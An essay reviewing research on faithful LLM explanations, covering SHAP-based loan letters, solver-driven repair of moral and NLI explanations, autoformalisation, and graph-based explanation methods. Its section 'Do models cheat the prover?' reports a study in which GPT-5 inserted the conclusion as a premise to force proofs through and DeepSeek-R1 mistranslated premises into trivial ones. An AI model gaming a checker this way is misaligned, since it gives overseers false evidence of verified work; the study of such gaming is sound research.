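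The loop corrected most errors that came from the models' expectations. For example, one original narrative described a lack of family support as a disadvantage for a student, although the table showed the opposite. The corrections suggest that the models can describe a surprising effect but often don't unless something draws attention to it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left one of these errors uncorrected.

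These counts need some caution because the model that guided the revisions also produced the final score. If its extraction missed an error, the narrative counted as faithful. He and Martens did not look for such misses, arguing that earlier tests had found none. They found false alarms, often where the text called one feature's effect "slight" and another's "minor", which leaves their order unclear. Some of Claude's revisions replaced this wording with phrases such as "second most impactful", which made the order clearer to both people and the extractor.

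Taking a majority vote among five extractors cut Claude's remaining errors from 3 to 1 in the simplest version. It often made the results worse for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the best extractor of the five, because weaker models could outvote it. Allowing up to nine revisions instead of two improved the results only slightly for most models. Many of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording that the extractors misread.

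### A perfect account of a misleading table

He and Martens's experiments and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* both treat the SHAP table as correct. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that language models should put auditable attribution rankings into words, not replace the methods that produce them. This is sound advice for text faithfulness, but it makes every narrative depend on what SHAP measures.

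*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that SHAP can give a misleading account of a model's reasons. In one of the paper's examples, with loan labels added here, a model gives everyone with a guarantor a credit score of 1. People without a guarantor score 1.5 if they have savings and −0.5 if they don't. An applicant with both a guarantor and savings therefore scores 1, and the guarantor alone determines that score.

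If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 0.75. Learning about the guarantor first raises the expected score by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Learning about the guarantor after the savings lowers it by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. These changes average to 0, which is the guarantor's SHAP value. The savings add 0.5 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their SHAP value is 0.25.

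A perfectly accurate narrative would tell the applicant that their savings raised the score and the guarantor had no influence. The applicant would then expect the score to fall if they spent the savings, but it would stay at 1.

SHAP correctly calculates the guarantor's average contribution as zero, and it was never meant to identify which feature guarantees a result. But this does not justify a letter that presents SHAP's numbers as the reasons for a decision.

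Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP's rankings with those of a logic-based alternative on 11 datasets. The average overlap among the top features ranged from 0 to 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the datasets with the highest overlap. The comparison shows that the choice of method often changes the explanation, but not which ranking is better.

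Feature attributions can change even when the method and the model stay the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) calculated SHAP values for one person in US census data. Age was the most important feature, but it dropped to fifth when they grouped ages into 12 ranges for the explanation, without changing the predictive model. Both tables were consistent with the model's prediction. A lender worried about an age discrimination claim could choose the second table, and a language model could describe it accurately.

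SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, warns of the same problem in credit. Different methods, or the same method with different comparison data, can give materially different reasons for the same decision. Lenders can then pick the explanation that puts the responsibility on the borrower.

A good narrative can also make an unreliable prediction look sound. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 forecasts of a household's electricity use and asked them to judge how large the error was. They chose the correct error range in 41.7% of cases when they saw the SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and in 39.2% when they also read a narrative. Narratives did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they seemed to make the judges worse at spotting forecasts based on unusual inputs. The judges were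 language models standing in for lay readers, so people might respond differently.

Models' explanations are particularly weak when they give advice, because a SHAP table describes the current prediction, not what would happen if a feature changed. One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to a German loan applicant scored 100% for values, signs and ranks, but it told the applicant that the most effective step would be to shorten the loan from 48 months to around 18. The table showed that the 48-month term had counted against the applicant, but not that an 18-month term would lead to approval.

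Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP can fail to beat random guessing at questions of this kind, even for fairly ordinary classes of model. They do not prove that it usually fails this badly. They also point out that running the model repeatedly can answer a specific question better than SHAP does. For example, the lender could run the random forest again with an 18-month term before sending its advice.

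## Can a logic solver check and repair an explanation?

Sometimes there is no decision path or attribution table to start from. If someone asks a language model why an action is wrong, or why one sentence follows from another, the only material is the model's own answer. Some researchers therefore reverse the order of the pipeline: the model writes the explanation first, and the system builds a structure from that text in order to test it. The test uses a solver, a program that decides by fixed rules whether a conclusion follows from given premises. A typical system works in a loop:

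1. The language model drafts a conclusion and an explanation.
2. It translates each sentence into a formal language, a step known as autoformalisation.
3. The solver tries to prove the conclusion from the translated sentences.
4. If it finds a proof, the system deletes any sentence that the proof didn't use, and stops.
5. If it finds none, the system asks the model for the missing premises and returns to step 2.

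### Proving that it is wrong to crush a frog

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called Logic-Explainer. It takes a statement about a wrongful act and explains which moral norm the act violates, such as care, fairness or authority.

A parser first labels the semantic roles (who did what to whom) in "I crushed the frog", with "I" as the agent, "crushed" as the action and "the frog" as the patient. Given these labels in its prompt, GPT-3.5 generates the norm of care and an explanation that crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force and frogs are animals. It then translates these sentences into Prolog, a logic programming language in which `:-` means "if". The researchers supplied the first rule below, a moral principle, and the others come from GPT-3.5's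 explanation.

```prolog
violate_care_physical(X,Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y).
compression(X) :- crush(X).
pushing_force(X) :- compression(X).
animal(Y) :- frog(Y).
```

The solver works backwards from the violation, which requires an animal and physical harm. A frog is an animal, but no rule defines physical harm, so an ordinary Prolog program would fail here. Logic-Explainer's solver also accepts words with similar meanings, which it finds by comparing numerical representations of how people use them. "Physical harm" scores 0.672 against "crush", 0.776 against "compression" and 0.823 against "pushing force", so the solver uses "pushing force". Because the crushing is a pushing force, it counts as physical harm, and the act violates care. GPT-3.5 had named the same norm, so the system counts the explanation as valid.

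The verdict is right, but the decisive step relies on a resemblance between words. By the same reasoning, someone who pushes a dog off a sofa has physically harmed it. Another proof in the paper, about someone who lifted their parents' credit cards, is worse. It concludes that this is theft by matching "their credit cards" with "lifting credit card without permission", at a similarity of 0.81. The proof doesn't depend on anyone having lifted the cards, so it would reach the same conclusion about someone who gave them back.

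The repair steps are easier to see in another case, "I left from the prison without checking out". GPT-3.5 first wrote that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps people safe. The solver found no proof, because neither sentence links leaving to disobedience. The system then prompted GPT-3.5 for the missing premises and got seven sentences, one of which described leaving without permission as disobedience. The solver could now prove a violation of authority, and the system cut the explanation to three sentences.

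### Better arguments, similar verdicts

Quan and colleagues tested Logic-Explainer on 166 easy and 145 hard statements. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-3.5 reasons step by step without a solver. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Easy: valid | Easy: valid, no unused premises | Hard: valid | Hard: valid, no unused premises |
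|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22.9% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| Logic-Explainer, before repair | 40.4% | 5.4% | 31.7% | 6.9% |
| After one round | 53.6% | 40.4% | 41.4% | 31.8% |
| After three rounds | 65.1% | 62.1% | 55.2% | 51.8% |

Among the valid explanations, the share with unused premises fell from 86.6% to 4.6% on the easy set and from 78.3% to 6.2% on the hard set. This drop was almost guaranteed because the system deletes sentences the proof doesn't need and then counts how many unneeded ones are left. The rise in validity is more interesting, but nearly half of the gain over chain-of-thought prompting came from the prompt with semantic roles, before any repair.

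The same solver guides the repair and scores the explanations. An explanation counts as valid if the norm the solver derives matches the one GPT-3.5 named, and GPT-3.5 can change its answer between rounds. Each round therefore gives the two norms another chance to match, whether or not they are correct.

Labels from three human annotators provide an independent check. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the labels, Logic-Explainer's choice of norm improved over three rounds from 52.8 to 57.6 on the easy set and from 58.3 to 58.6 on the hard set. People scored 85.1 on the easy set and 83.4 on the hard set. Validity rose by about 24 percentage points over the same rounds, so the loop mostly improved the form of GPT-3.5's arguments, while its verdicts stayed about as accurate as before.

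People also examined a sample of the failed explanations. On average, 82.1% of these lacked a plausible premise, and the rest contained no recognisable argument. This supports asking for missing premises. But Quan and colleagues report no similar check of the explanations that passed, which are the ones a user would see.

Validity also has no bearing on process faithfulness, because the loop searches for any argument that leads to the norm, regardless of why GPT-3.5 chose that norm.

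### Replacing word similarity with exact proofs

*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's next system, Explanation-Refiner. It uses Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that checks each step of a formal proof, instead of relying on word similarity. The first drafts were explanations people had written for three existing datasets: e-SNLI, which describes everyday scenes, and QASC and WorldTree, which contain science questions.

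In one e-SNLI example, a woman looks through a photo album, and the explanation has to show that "there is a lady with a book".

| Round | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. | No proof |
| 1 | A woman can be called a lady. A photo album is a type of book. | No proof |
| 2 | As in round 1, plus: if a woman is perusing a photo album, she is with a book. | Proof |

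Most readers would have accepted the first version, but the prover needs each link spelled out, including the one between perusing a book and being "with" it. In English, the new sentence makes the one about photo albums unnecessary because it already places the woman with a book. In the formal version, she is only with the album, so the proof still needs both sentences. The system removes sentences that are redundant in the formal translation, which may not be the ones that are redundant for a reader.

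Exact matching can also reject a good explanation because it uses a synonym. In another example, the explanation has to show that a bartender "dressed in all black" is "a person in black". The prover failed with the premise that a person *wearing* black is in black, and succeeded once the model had changed "wearing" to "dressed". Logic-Explainer's solver might have matched the two words, but it would also have accepted the credit-card proof. Low validity rates for first drafts therefore partly reflect how literally the prover matches words.

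With GPT-4, the share of valid explanations rose within ten rounds from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, where an explanation can have up to 16 sentences. The results depended heavily on the translation. Llama 2 70B could repair only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations by itself, but 65% when GPT-4 did the translating.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on translation. Its system, Faithful-Refiner, has the language model parse each sentence before formalising it. For "The father and son kicked the ball", the parse identifies "the father and son" as the subject and "the ball" as the object. The formula should then contain a father, a son, a ball and a kick, with the father and son as agents. This gives the model less opportunity to invent predicates, or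 formal terms, that have no counterpart in the sentence, as Llama 3.1 70B often did in the older system.

| System, both with DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner: valid at first | 25% | 4% | 3% |
| Explanation-Refiner: valid after repair | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| Explanation-Refiner: average rounds | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Faithful-Refiner: valid at first | 41% | 17% | 7% |
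| Faithful-Refiner: valid after repair | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| Faithful-Refiner: average rounds | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Faithful-Refiner also makes extra checks and plans its proofs differently, so the improvement isn't due to parsing alone. To isolate the value of the prover's feedback, the researchers told the model only that the proof had failed, instead of also identifying the failed step as usual. GPT-4o's final validity on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17%. This is good evidence that a formal proof helps a model find gaps in its argument, beyond the benefit of more attempts.

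Quan and colleagues measured how well the formulas matched the text by turning them back into English with fixed rules and comparing the result with the original sentence. Average similarity rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on e-SNLI, from 0.57 to 0.78 on QASC and from 0.42 to 0.60 on WorldTree. But the measure is crude. In the paper's example, a formula for "The boy is inside of the building" that leaves out the building still scores 0.81, which is higher than any of these averages.

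The prover's verdict can also change between runs on the same input, so *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which reuses the group's method for correcting syntax errors, takes a majority vote across runs.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that those premises are true or that they mean the same as the text.

Suppose the bank runs its letter about the short credit history through the loop. The solver can't derive a refusal from "your credit history is two years long", so the system prompts the model for the missing premise. The model adds that the bank refuses anyone with less than three years of credit history. The proof now succeeds, but the letter explicitly states a rule that the bank doesn't have, which the original letter only implied. The one advantage is that an explicit rule is easier to compare with the tree.

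People checked whether Explanation-Refiner's repaired explanations were true. They found no false statements in the e-SNLI and WorldTree explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On QASC, 2.27% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's contained one, which works out to one explanation per model. A typical error was the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. These results are encouraging, but they concern facts that a model could have learned in training, so they may not extend to something like a bank's lending rules.

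The other gap, between the text and the formulas, is harder to see because the prover checks only the formulas. Quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", are a common source of errors. Faithful-Refiner prompts the language model to look for quantifiers that are too broad, as in "all animals are mammals". When the researchers removed this check, DeepSeek-V3's final validity on QASC rose slightly, from 90% to 93%. But people found quantifier errors in 35% of a sample of translations made without it, compared with 15% for a version that kept the check but lacked a different step. The sample included failed attempts, so 35% isn't the error rate among accepted explanations. Still, the translations became worse without lowering the validity score.

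One weakness of the check is that it compares the formula with the real world instead of with the sentence. If an explanation claimed that all animals are mammals, the model might correct the formula but leave the false sentence in the text.

*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translations of mathematical reasoning, calls this silent correction, where an invalid step becomes true in its formal version. It also defines error induction, where a valid step becomes false, and semantic drift, which covers other changes of meaning. Error induction is usually easy to detect because the proof fails, but silent correction makes a faulty explanation look verified.

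Systems that retry until a formula works seem especially prone to changing the meaning of the original text. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a tool that checks students' mathematical proofs with Lean, another theorem prover. Experts judged that the tool handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high. Sometimes Lean couldn't process a step because of a small error, and the language model corrected the error despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

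More capable models won't necessarily translate proofs more faithfully, since they are also better at finding a correct proof where the written one fails. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), ChatGPT-6 (Astra Ultra) "translated" a wrong proof into a correct one that Lean accepted, so Lean's acceptance was no evidence for the written argument. Even when the written and formal proofs are both correct, they may reach the conclusion by different steps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tries to prevent this by splitting the written proof into segments before formalising it.

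A formula can also be true but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to translate. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that some point is at least as high as every other point. One translation swaps "some" and "every", so that for every point there is some point at least as high. This is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. A prover will accept it, and nothing in the proof will show that the formula no longer expresses the original theorem.

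Language models can compare a formula with its source but have trouble when the answer depends on context. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) withheld the background needed to judge 146 items. OpenAI's Astra recognised only 28.2% of the undecidable items as undecidable.

### Do models cheat the prover?

If a model writes both the translation and the proof, it could change the premises until the proof works. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (April 2026), Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut looked for this by having two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean and prove them. They call it gaming when an unfaithful translation lets a proof succeed that a faithful one would not, regardless of intent.

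In the one-stage design, the model wrote the translation and the proof together, and could answer that the conclusion was uncertain. It mostly gave that answer when it had no proof. Its answers of true or false were right 94% to 98% of the time. In other runs, the researchers told the models which answer to prove, and sometimes hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. They examined 124 wrong answers across all the one-stage runs, and 95 of them had a faithful translation. The translation was unfaithful in 17 of the 49 errors made with the hint and 12 of the 75 made without it.

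For some problems, a model proved the conclusion both true and false. In one of the two datasets, this was mostly because the problems were faulty, though it had seemed to be better evidence of gaming. One set of premises stated both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, and anything follows from a contradiction. Faithful-Refiner guards against this by having the prover try to derive "False" from the premises, which is possible only if they contradict each other.

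Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the one-stage design. They then tried a seemingly stricter two-stage design, in which the model first committed to a translation and then had to prove the conclusion without changing that translation. Accuracy on true-or-false answers fell to between 70% and 91%, and the two models made different kinds of errors.

GPT-5 broke the rule by adding premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it added the conclusion as a premise. It tended to do this after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the premises at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the first.

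Both patterns appear in a problem with a premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof requires a rule that connects the city with the event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't reach the conclusion, and added the conclusion as a premise, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", and it correctly answered "true".

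An ordinary program can catch GPT-5's addition by comparing the two stages. That comparison can't detect DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, and Claude Opus 4.5, the language model that judged faithfulness, also missed it. Kim and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand and found six subtle errors that the judge had missed, so the finding of no systematic gaming covers only the kinds of gaming that their methods could detect. The two-stage design may also have encouraged GPT-5's behaviour, because the model couldn't correct a poor translation later.

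Adding a premise counts as cheating in this experiment, but it's what a model is supposed to do in a repair loop. Explanation-Refiner requests better premises after a failed proof, which is when GPT-5 most often assumed the conclusion. In an explanation, the equivalent is a sentence that only restates what it should explain. Quan and colleagues had people check the repaired explanations for such sentences. They found few overall and none in e-SNLI, although the last sentence of the photo-album explanation comes close.

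### Explaining a proof from fixed premises

A system can rule out invented premises by fixing the permitted ones in advance. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) did this in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* with ontologies, which are machine-readable collections of statements about how concepts relate. An ontology might state that every violinist plays a violin, that a violin is an instrument, and that anyone who plays an instrument is a musician. It follows that every violinist is a musician.

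The models received a conclusion and a list of statements, half of them irrelevant. They had to pick out the statements they needed, reduce each to its relevant part and derive the conclusion step by step. A program checked whether every step followed from the given statements or from earlier correct steps. The table covers 350 conclusions from Snomed CT, a large medical ontology, with the rules of inference included in the prompt.

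| Model | Answers in the required format | Overlap with the needed statements | Fully correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83.4% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% | 95.9% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.4% | 42.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.7% | 39.8% | 6.6% |

The last two columns count only answers in the required format. Counting all answers, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave a fully correct proof about 78% of the time. The last two models almost always produced something that looked like a proof, but it was almost always wrong. o4-mini and Qwen3-32B handled long chains of simple links well but struggled with conclusions that required combining statements in less direct ways, as in the violinist example.

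Irrelevant statements did more harm. When the prompt contained no rules or examples and had as many irrelevant statements as relevant ones, o4-mini gave a fully correct and correctly formatted proof in about 74% of cases. That fell to about 35% when there were 20 times as many irrelevant statements as relevant ones. Using a program to select the relevant statements first would therefore help, much as a decision path shows which tests matter.

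Yang and colleagues also removed some of the necessary statements, which is the situation a repair loop has to handle. The same model was good at recognising that something was missing, scoring about 0.93 out of 1. But as more statements were removed, it became up to 38% worse at identifying which remaining statements were relevant. A loop that starts from a very incomplete explanation may therefore discard necessary sentences.

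When the researchers gave o4-mini the statements in English instead of formal notation, it chose the relevant ones almost as well (96.0% overlap), but the program could no longer check the steps. The high scores for correct proofs therefore apply to formal notation that few patients or loan applicants could read. Translating such a proof into English would require either templates or free rewriting by a language model, and the experiment didn't test whether the result would still be faithful.

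## Do knowledge graphs and argument graphs make explanations more faithful?

Most people can read a small graph more easily than a formal proof. An explanation can use a graph in two very different ways. The bank could give its language model a graph of facts about the applicant to cite in the letter, while a separate model decides on the loan. Or it could set out the arguments for and against the loan as a graph and calculate the decision from them. A graph of facts may keep invented details out of the letter, but it contains the reasons for the decision only if the bank used it to decide.

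### Facts to cite

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each naming two things and the relation between them. Researchers have used such graphs to explain, for instance, why a post is hateful. Du's *Making Natural Language Reasoning Explainable and Faithful*, the summary of a 2024 conference talk, gives a simpler example with four triples. The first, `<Anne, daughter, Jean>`, means that Anne is Jean's daughter. The others record that Jean is Robert's youngest child, that Jean is Louis's great-grandson, and that Philips taught Robert.

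The question is who taught Anne's paternal grandfather. The answer is Philips, found by following a path, or chain of triples, from Anne to Jean to Robert to Philips. Without the graph, the model wrongly identified Robert as Louis's great-grandson, found no teacher for Louis and answered "unknown".

In *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning*, Li and Du (2023) tested a method in which the language model itself extracts triples from the documents and is then prompted with both the documents and the triples. They used GPT-3.5 and 500 questions from each of two datasets. They also tried a prompt that listed every possible pair of names and phrases from the documents but no relations. Two people then checked the model's reasoning on 100 questions from the second dataset for factual errors and hallucinations.

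| Prompt | Exact answers, HotpotQA | Exact answers, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Reasoning judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 59% | 43% | 81% |
| Documents and bare pairs | 62% | 46% | 87% |
| Documents and triples | 64% | 49% | 88% |

The triples improved the reasoning by seven percentage points, but the bare pairs, which state no facts, improved it by six. With 100 questions, even the seven-point gain could be partly chance. One error suggests that a list of names might be enough because it keeps the model from garbling them. Asked where the singer of a Eurovision song was born, GPT-3.5 turned Upper Bavaria into "Upper Sing" and answered "Germany Sing". A current model would be unlikely to garble a name like this, so it might gain less from the list.

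The extracted graph can also omit information needed to answer the question. In about three of the 100 cases, a length limit cut the graph short, and GPT-3.5's reply was that the graph contained no information about the question, although the same prompt included the full documents. Li and Du argue that the graph is itself an explanation, fully grounded in the text. But in one of their printed examples, the answer is a princess's paternal grandfather, Prince Robert, and none of the three triples shown mentions him. An ordinary program could confirm that these triples are well formed without detecting that he is missing.

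A few volunteers compared explanations for ten questions and strongly preferred the graphs to the written reasoning, mainly because they would have had to check the facts in the writing. But their preference doesn't show that GPT-3.5 used the graphs to reach its answers.

### Concepts chosen by a graph network

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *XplainLLM*, had a more ambitious aim, which was to use a graph to find out why a model chose an answer. Their dataset contains 24,204 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The answers came from systems built on Llama 3 8B (2024) and RoBERTa-large (2019). The method has four steps:

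1. A program looks up the question and the answer options in ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday concepts. It keeps the 200 concepts that score as most relevant, using the language model's own representation of the text.
2. A graph attention network, a neural network that operates on graphs, repeatedly updates each concept's numerical representation with a weighted mix of its neighbours' representations. For each concept, these attention weights add up to 1.
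3. A final layer combines the network's output with the language model's representation of the question and picks an answer.
4. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 Turbo receives the answer and the concepts with the most attention. It explains why the system chose that answer and why it rejected the others.

One question was what parents tell a child to do on the weekend. The system chose "clean room" instead of "go out to play". Its top concepts were "place_baseball", "asleep", "subway", "ups" and "mentors". According to the explanation, the subway "could symbolize daily routines", such as cleaning a room.

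The prompt encourages this kind of invention because it asks why each concept supports the chosen answer, when the method doesn't establish that any of them did. Attention weights are never negative, so unlike SHAP values they can't distinguish a concept that counted for the answer from one that counted against it. The final layer also receives the language model's representation directly, so the answer may barely depend on the graph. Even a perfect explanation would describe the combined system, not Llama 3 or RoBERTa on its own. A better test would check whether removing "subway" from the graph changes the answer.

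Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the explanations' faithfulness, completeness and accuracy from 1 to 5. They gave it the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the computation that the explanation was supposed to describe. It gave the weekend explanation 1 for faithfulness. It gave 4 to one that explained a correct answer and listed "abiogenesis" and "sneerer" among the top concepts, even though the explanation described these as seemingly unrelated to the question. Explanations of correct answers averaged 0.74 out of 1 for faithfulness, and those of incorrect answers 0.66. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the systems reasoned less sensibly when they were wrong. But a faithful account of bad reasoning should score as high as one of good reasoning, so the rating probably reflects plausibility.

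The same goes for the human ratings. Three experts and 50 members of the public rated 20 explanations. The public, again without seeing how the system had reached its answers, rated the explanations' accuracy at 0.87 out of 1 when the answer was right and 0.64 when it was wrong.

Chen and colleagues also added five explanations from the dataset to other models' prompts as examples. On 20 questions chosen to provoke hallucinations, GPT-4 Turbo's faithfulness rating rose from 0.73 to 0.81, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 0.70 to 0.67. GPT-4 Turbo's gain is hard to interpret as process faithfulness, because the examples describe how other systems supposedly reached their answers. The questions also came from the same dataset as the examples, so some prompts may have included an explanation for the question being tested.

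### Explaining a ranking that is already fixed

Some systems separate the explanation from the decision by design. In *X-KGRank*, Rajpurohit and Patel (2026) built a film recommender from about a million ratings by 6,040 people. One model learns a list of numbers for each user and each film, then multiplies and adds them to get a score. These scores alone determine the ranking. A language model then writes two sentences about each recommended film.

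For the less popular half of the films, a program searches a graph of users, films and genres for a path between the user and the film, and adds the path to the prompt. If the program finds no direct path, it looks for a shared genre, and then for films that many of the same people have rated. If both searches fail, it inserts a placeholder link. Rajpurohit and Patel justify this by saying that the language model always needs something to ground its prompt. But a placeholder contains no evidence, so the model has to make up a reason that only looks grounded. It would be better to tell the user that the search found no connection.

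Real paths can be almost as uninformative. In a demonstration, a user asked for a mind-bending thriller with an unexpected plot twist. A text search returned *What Lies Beneath*, which fits the request, and *Twister*, a disaster film about tornadoes. Both came with the same path, which showed that the user had given *Girl, Interrupted* four stars and another user, User 90, had given it three.

The path stops at User 90 without reaching either film. Flan-T5-large, a small model from 2022, then described *Twister* as a mind-bending thriller with unexpected plot twists, which just repeats the request.

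Even with a useful path, a model can invent details that the path doesn't cover. In an explanation to a user, Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) named John Landis as the director of *52 Pick-Up*, which John Frankenheimer directed. The path in the prompt contained only ratings. Rajpurohit and Patel scored explanations by features such as length, sentence structure and whether they mentioned the title, and they acknowledge that this score doesn't measure accuracy. On 16 cases, Qwen averaged 0.97 and the larger Mistral 7B averaged 0.94, although Mistral gave correct facts where Qwen invented them.

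They also report that their film rankings were 17% better than rankings by popularity. This improvement comes from the scoring model. They did not compare explanations written with and without a path, so the study can't show whether the graph helped.

A sentence such as "people who rated *Braveheart* also rated this film" can still be true and useful, but it becomes unfaithful when the system presents it as the reason the film was ranked third.

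### Calculating a verdict from arguments

The gap between decision and explanation is smaller if the graph produces the verdict. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a method of this kind for judging whether claims are true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a separate prompt, it gives each argument a base strength between 0 and 1. The claim has a base strength too, and a fixed formula combines the three numbers. If *b* is the claim's base strength, *s* the supporter's and *a* the attacker's, then the claim's final strength is:

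- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if the supporter is stronger
- *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if the attacker is stronger
- *b* if they are equally strong

The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose the bank uses this method on the claim that its applicant will repay the loan. The supporting argument, with a strength of 0.6, is that the applicant has had the same job for six years. The attacking argument, with a strength of 0.8, is that the applicant's debts of €14,000 are more than half their yearly income. If the claim starts at 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant then shows that most of the debt is an interest-free loan from their parents. A loan officer lowers the attacking argument's strength to 0.5, and the verdict changes.

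| Case | Claim starts at | Supporter | Attacker | Final strength | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Officer weakens the attacker | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Grant |
| Claim starts higher | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.56 | Grant |

This is an advantage over an ordinary letter, where correcting a sentence doesn't change the decision. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, lowering the strength of one badly reasoned attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 changed the verdict from "false" to "true", which was correct. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website where users can adjust each argument's strength with a slider or add their own arguments, and the system recalculates the verdict.

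Freedman and colleagues prove that raising a supporter's strength never lowers the claim's final strength, although it may have no effect. For example, if a claim has several supporters and one already has a strength of 1, strengthening another makes no difference.

The last row of the table shows a weakness. The bank grants the loan even though the argument against the applicant is stronger, because the claim started at 0.7. In one version of the method, every claim starts at 0.5, so the outcome depends only on the arguments. In the other, each claim starts at the language model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

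That estimate can matter more than the arguments. In one of the paper's examples, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument with a strength of 0.85 and an attacking argument with a strength of 0.70, and it ends at 0.75. The formula would give 0.575 from a neutral start, so the claim must have started at about 0.7. The two arguments together raised this initial guess, which nothing in the graph explains, by only about 0.05.

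The arguments fully explain the verdict only when a neutral start replaces the model's own estimate, but this change reduces accuracy. Freedman and colleagues tested eight language models, none newer than 2024, on three sets of claims. When each claim had just one supporting and one attacking argument, the neutral start was less accurate in 21 of 22 comparisons. On medical claims, GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with a neutral start and 83% with its own estimate, compared with 85% when it just answered "true" or "false".

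### One set of arguments for every case

The method also builds a new graph for every claim, so correcting one graph does not affect the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* with ArgEval, a system in which the language model writes the arguments before it sees any case. They applied it to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model used four clinical guidelines to build a graph of arguments for each of nine treatments, and attached a condition to each argument. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a brain area with a vital function or if the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general fitness.

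For each patient, the language model only has to extract facts such as age and tumour location from a description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and the formula calculates a score for each treatment.

Dejl and colleagues tested the system on 360 invented patients, comparing its scores with recommendations that followed rules reviewed by an oncologist. The table shows how often the two matched. The ranges for ArgEval cover eight versions with different settings.

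| Model (both 2025) | Scores treatments directly | Writes new arguments for each patient (best version) | ArgEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.8% | 86.8% | 44.3% to 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.3% | 86.2% | 62.8% to 88.2% |

The best version of ArgEval was competitive and generated about a quarter as much text as direct scoring. But the results depended heavily on the settings, since a flaw in a shared graph affects every patient. The matching rule was also lenient, counting a score of 0.6 as correct whether the right label was "recommended" or "maybe recommended".

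Because patients share the graphs, a correction made for one can apply to many. Dejl and colleagues took a mediocre version and corrected its recommendations for one elderly patient. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about a high dose of radiotherapy until that option's score fell just below 0.5. They also reworded two definitions, because the model had not recognised that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, rules out surgery. Across all patients, the share of labels matched rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

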